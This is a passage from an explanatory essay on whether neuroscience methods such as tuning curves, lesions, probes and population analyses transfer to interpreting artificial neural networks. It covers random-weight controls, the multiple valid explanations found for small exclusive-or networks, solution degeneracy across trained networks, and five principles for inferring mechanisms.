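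The first claim is only partly supported. We can show that a method missed a function only if we already know the function, and for most of the brain we don't. The clearest failure was on the microprocessor, but the population methods missed the adder too. Single-cell methods have also succeeded, for example in finding the orientation-tuned cells of the visual cortex. The record supports the narrower claim that these methods can produce a convincing account that is incomplete or wrong.

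The second claim is mostly right about the methods. A list of the texts that activate a neuron is a kind of tuning curve, and an ablation is a lesion. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations, does the same job as a physiologist's decoder.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that biological networks are substantially more complex than artificial ones. But Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a method should work on any data that meet its assumptions, whether or not the system otherwise resembles a brain. Artificial networks meet many of the assumptions of neuroscience methods better than a microprocessor does, because they consist of many simple units that work in parallel and respond to weighted sums of their inputs. Researchers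 can also observe and change more in an artificial network than in a brain, and this difference matters more to the argument from precedent than the difference in complexity.

### What full access removes

| In an artificial network | In a brain | Problem removed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read every activation and weight | Recordings cover a small sample of cells and few of their connections | Missing units and inputs |
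| The same input produces the same activations | Responses vary from trial to trial | Noise |
| Researchers can set any internal value to any number | Lesions, drugs and light usually affect many cells at once | Crude interventions |
| Researchers know what training rewarded | Nobody wrote down an objective for evolution | Some uncertainty about the task |

These differences would settle several of the disputes about the motor cortex. Researchers would not have to guess how much of its activity came from the thalamus, because the recording would include the input. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that researchers can edit single connections in an artificial network, which is finer control than switching neurons on or off with light. It also notes that when researchers use an artificial network to design the ideal stimulus for a biological neuron, the stimulus may contain features that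 excite the network but not the neuron.

The last row of the table is the weakest. A language model is trained to predict the next token, but we can't tell from that objective whether the model counts characters to do so.

Three problems remain even with full access to a network. Researchers still have to choose a unit, since a complete record of a model's neurons doesn't show whether neurons, features or curves will explain a behaviour best. They also have to choose inputs, because nobody can run a model on every possible text, and they need a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor in a microprocessor and all its wiring, but their analyses still didn't explain how it processed information. Lindsay sees a benefit in having complete data, because researchers can no longer blame an unrecorded brain region when their explanation fails.

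The precedent can also be a reason for optimism. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points to how much researchers have managed to read from brains under much worse conditions, and suggests that larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret. If poor access was the main obstacle in neuroscience, the same methods should do better on artificial networks, where researchers have full access.

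### Testing the methods themselves

Lindsay proposes using artificial networks to find out which of neuroscience's methods work, by applying each method to many networks and grading the result:

1. The method finds nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but not enough to suggest an experiment.
3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the method suggested.

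Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images, and a form of PCA separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise, which is a grade 3 result. If the separation is real, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate, and if it does, the method reaches grade 4. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures. Methods that depend on internal noise or brain rhythms are harder to test this way, because most artificial networks have neither.

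Lindsay and David Bau, who had worked on the ski-resort network, later argued in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* that artificial networks would give neuroscience's tools "a much-needed test". Lindsay has also proposed merging the fields into a single science of "neural systems understanding", and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would benefit most.

Another kind of test uses a network built from a program, so its mechanism is known. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates small programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The exclusive-or example from mixed selectivity is simple enough to build by hand. Cell A fires for a light, cell B for a tone and cell C for both together. The network responds when A + B − 2C is above 0.5.

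Standard methods correctly identify C's role in this network. C's tuning shows that it fires only for the pair. Silencing C raises the sum for the pair from 0 to 2, so the network wrongly responds to the pair but makes no other mistakes. Researchers can also use an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. If they copy C's value from a run with both stimuli into a run with the light alone, the sum falls from 1 to −1 and the network stays silent, as expected if C represents the presence of both stimuli.

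Finding C in the compiled network is a minimum standard for a method. Human-written programs tend to have the tidy structure that people look for, and trained networks may not. Lindsay also warns that knowing the answer in advance can guide an investigator to it, and would rather test methods on trained networks whose mechanism nobody knows, then check the results with follow-up experiments. A compiled network is still useful for catching bad methods, since a method that can't find C there is unlikely to find anything subtler. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) examined a different tool, the scores researchers use to compare a model's activity with a brain's, and found limits to what researchers can learn from them about a network's architecture.

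### Plausible findings in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any "learned mechanism" that a method finds in it is a false positive. Such a network can serve as a control, much like the surrogate data that physiologists used to test the finding of rotations in motor cortex activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on normal language models with autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked a language model to judge from the description whether the marked tokens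 activated the feature.

In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

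The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate, because a random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is correctly described as "fires for this word", but that feature comes from the text, not from anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that fires for only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally for eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features were more abstract, and stayed lower in random models. So the autoencoders may well have found real structure in the trained models, but a high average score was not evidence of it.

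A test that depends on the model's performance is harder to pass by accident, because a random model has no performance to recover. Tigges and colleagues used such a test when they replaced a neuron's activity with predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a 5 percent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

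The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after randomising its weights. Several components of its activity correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction removes the false correlations. The probe's success is harder to correct for, because a random network preserves some information about the words in a review. If a probe is right 85 percent of the time on a trained model and 80 percent on a random one, training accounts for only 5 of the 35 points by which the probe beats guessing at 50 percent.

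Such controls take little compute. The chance that a trained network gives a stronger result than all 20 random versions by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. The choice of which weights to randomise matters, because randomising all of them tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block's trained weights did.

### Several explanations for one network

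Random controls can't help when several explanations of a trained network fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly.

They started with the network's parts, testing every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that linked the inputs to the output, by running it with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

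They also worked top-down, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for neurons that could be carrying out each step. They tested these matches with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. But the explanations also included different algorithms, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far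 more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would dominate.

Redundancy is one source of multiple explanations. Suppose the exclusive-or network has a spare copy of C, called D, and responds when A + B − 2C − 2D is above 0.5:

| Units silenced | Sum for light alone | Sum for both stimuli | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| C and D | 1 | 2 | No |

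If a circuit works perfectly with units A, B and C, and also with A, B and D, silencing one unit at a time suggests that neither C nor D matters.

Compensation within a language model can similarly hide a part's role, even without a spare copy. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later parts of a model partly compensated after researchers removed attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. This effect, which interpretability researchers call self-repair, makes a part look less important than it is, the opposite of the error in the zebra finch experiments. Self-repair still occurs when researchers have full access to a model, but they can measure it. They can remove a head while holding the later parts at their original values to find the head's direct contribution.

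Having several explanations matters when they make different predictions, but may not if they all make the same useful ones. The two circuits above would behave differently if C failed, and two explanations of a language model could predict the same behavior on ordinary text but different behavior on a jailbreak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, then choosing interventions that would distinguish between them. In the circuit example, recording the sum as well as the response is enough to show that C and D both contribute.

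### Several networks for one task

A single network may have several explanations, and separately trained networks may work differently from one another. Huang, Singh and colleagues measured these differences in 3,400 networks whose units feed activity back to one another (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). In one of their four tasks, a network received brief positive or negative pulses on several channels and had to remember the latest pulse on each.

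Huang and colleagues usually trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped each at about the same error. They compared the networks' weights after reordering the units to match as well as possible, since the numbering of units is arbitrary. They also compared the rules by which activity changed over time, and measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than any in training.

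| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row resembles the crab's stomach circuit, where conductances differ more than the rhythm does. For a hard task, an account of one network's dynamics is more likely than an account of its weights to apply to another network. The third row is encouraging for large models, but Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant as they changed the size, which developers of language models don't necessarily do. The third row is also compatible with the findings of Méloux and colleagues, who counted the explanations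 of each network separately. Large networks could all work in the same way and still each have thousands of explanations that fit.

Ordinary training may also reveal only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity too similar to that of earlier networks. It reports that the resulting networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without the resting points that trained networks normally use as memory. Some did better than usual in difficult new conditions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a network that had learned to remember three channels, with eight resting points at the corners of a cube. Researchers could change the number of resting points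 by moving the network's weights through other solutions to the same task.

These results weaken a common inference in neuroscience. When an artificial network learns an animal's task and its activity resembles the animal's neural activity, the match may partly reflect the solutions that training tends to produce.

### Five principles and a worked case

Hu and colleagues respond to such problems with five principles for inferring mechanisms, which they drew from the history of neuroscience. They first warn that every result depends on how the researcher measured it. The exclusive-or network with the spare unit D shows how the principles work. Suppose an investigator doesn't know the network's design, and that the network also contains a unit G, which fires for the tone but has no outgoing connections.

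1. **Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.** Silencing C alone changes no answers, so an investigator committed to single units might dismiss it. Silencing C and D together causes an error, which suggests that the pair is a better unit.
2. **Separate information that is present from information that the network uses.** A probe can read the tone perfectly from G, but changing G has no effect on the response.
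3. **Separate whether a part matters from what it does.** C and D might detect the combination of light and tone, or they might lower the sum for every stimulus. If they lowered it for every stimulus, silencing them would raise the sum for the light alone. It stays at 1, so they detect the combination.
4. **Work out how the roles fit together.** D might be an independent copy of C or might depend on it. If D still fires for both stimuli after C is silent, they work in parallel.
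5. **Look for what stays the same elsewhere, then reconsider the unit.** Another network might solve the task with one unit for "light without tone" and one for "tone without light", and respond when either fires. It has nothing like C or D.

Both networks have units whose response to a combination of the stimuli isn't a simple sum. Any network that ends in a weighted sum and a threshold needs at least one such unit to solve exclusive-or, so a general explanation of the task should describe this property. Predicting the effect of damage to C still requires describing C and D.

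The first principle is the most relevant to the argument from precedent. It treats the choice between neurons and populations as a separate question for each behaviour, which can be answered with evidence from the levels above and below. Hu and colleagues don't expect researchers to try every level. They suggest checking whether the information is still in the population without the unit when a single unit seems to explain something, and whether a few units would be enough when a population pattern seems to explain it.

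The fifth principle has some support in language models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components changed. They also cite evidence that individual autoencoder features vary between training runs, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. The principles are advice, though, and nobody has shown that researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. The principles also don't help much with finding a good hypothesis.

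### Starting from the top or from the parts

A top-down investigator proposes what the network computes and then looks for that computation in the network. Theory can make this approach very effective, as it did for the fly's compass circuit. A proposed algorithm also indicates which interventions to try, which a long list of neuron descriptions doesn't.

Investigators risk finding only what they thought to look for, and confirming it with a weak test. Méloux and colleagues looked for two algorithms and found both, although they counted 56 that could have produced the same answers.

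Starting from the parts makes more sense when nobody knows what to look for. Developers don't specify most of what a language model learns, and an investigator can't list every hidden behaviour in advance. This approach is also most likely to work in artificial networks, because researchers can read every part and, in the models they studied in 2026, many neurons had easily described roles. Lindsay argues that revealing an unexpected mechanism is a much stronger demonstration of a method than recovering a known one. But examining the parts can produce too many explanations, as it did for a network with six hidden neurons.

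Researchers can use each approach to correct the other. In the line-length study, they needed the features to find the curve, which then gave them a simpler account than the features had.
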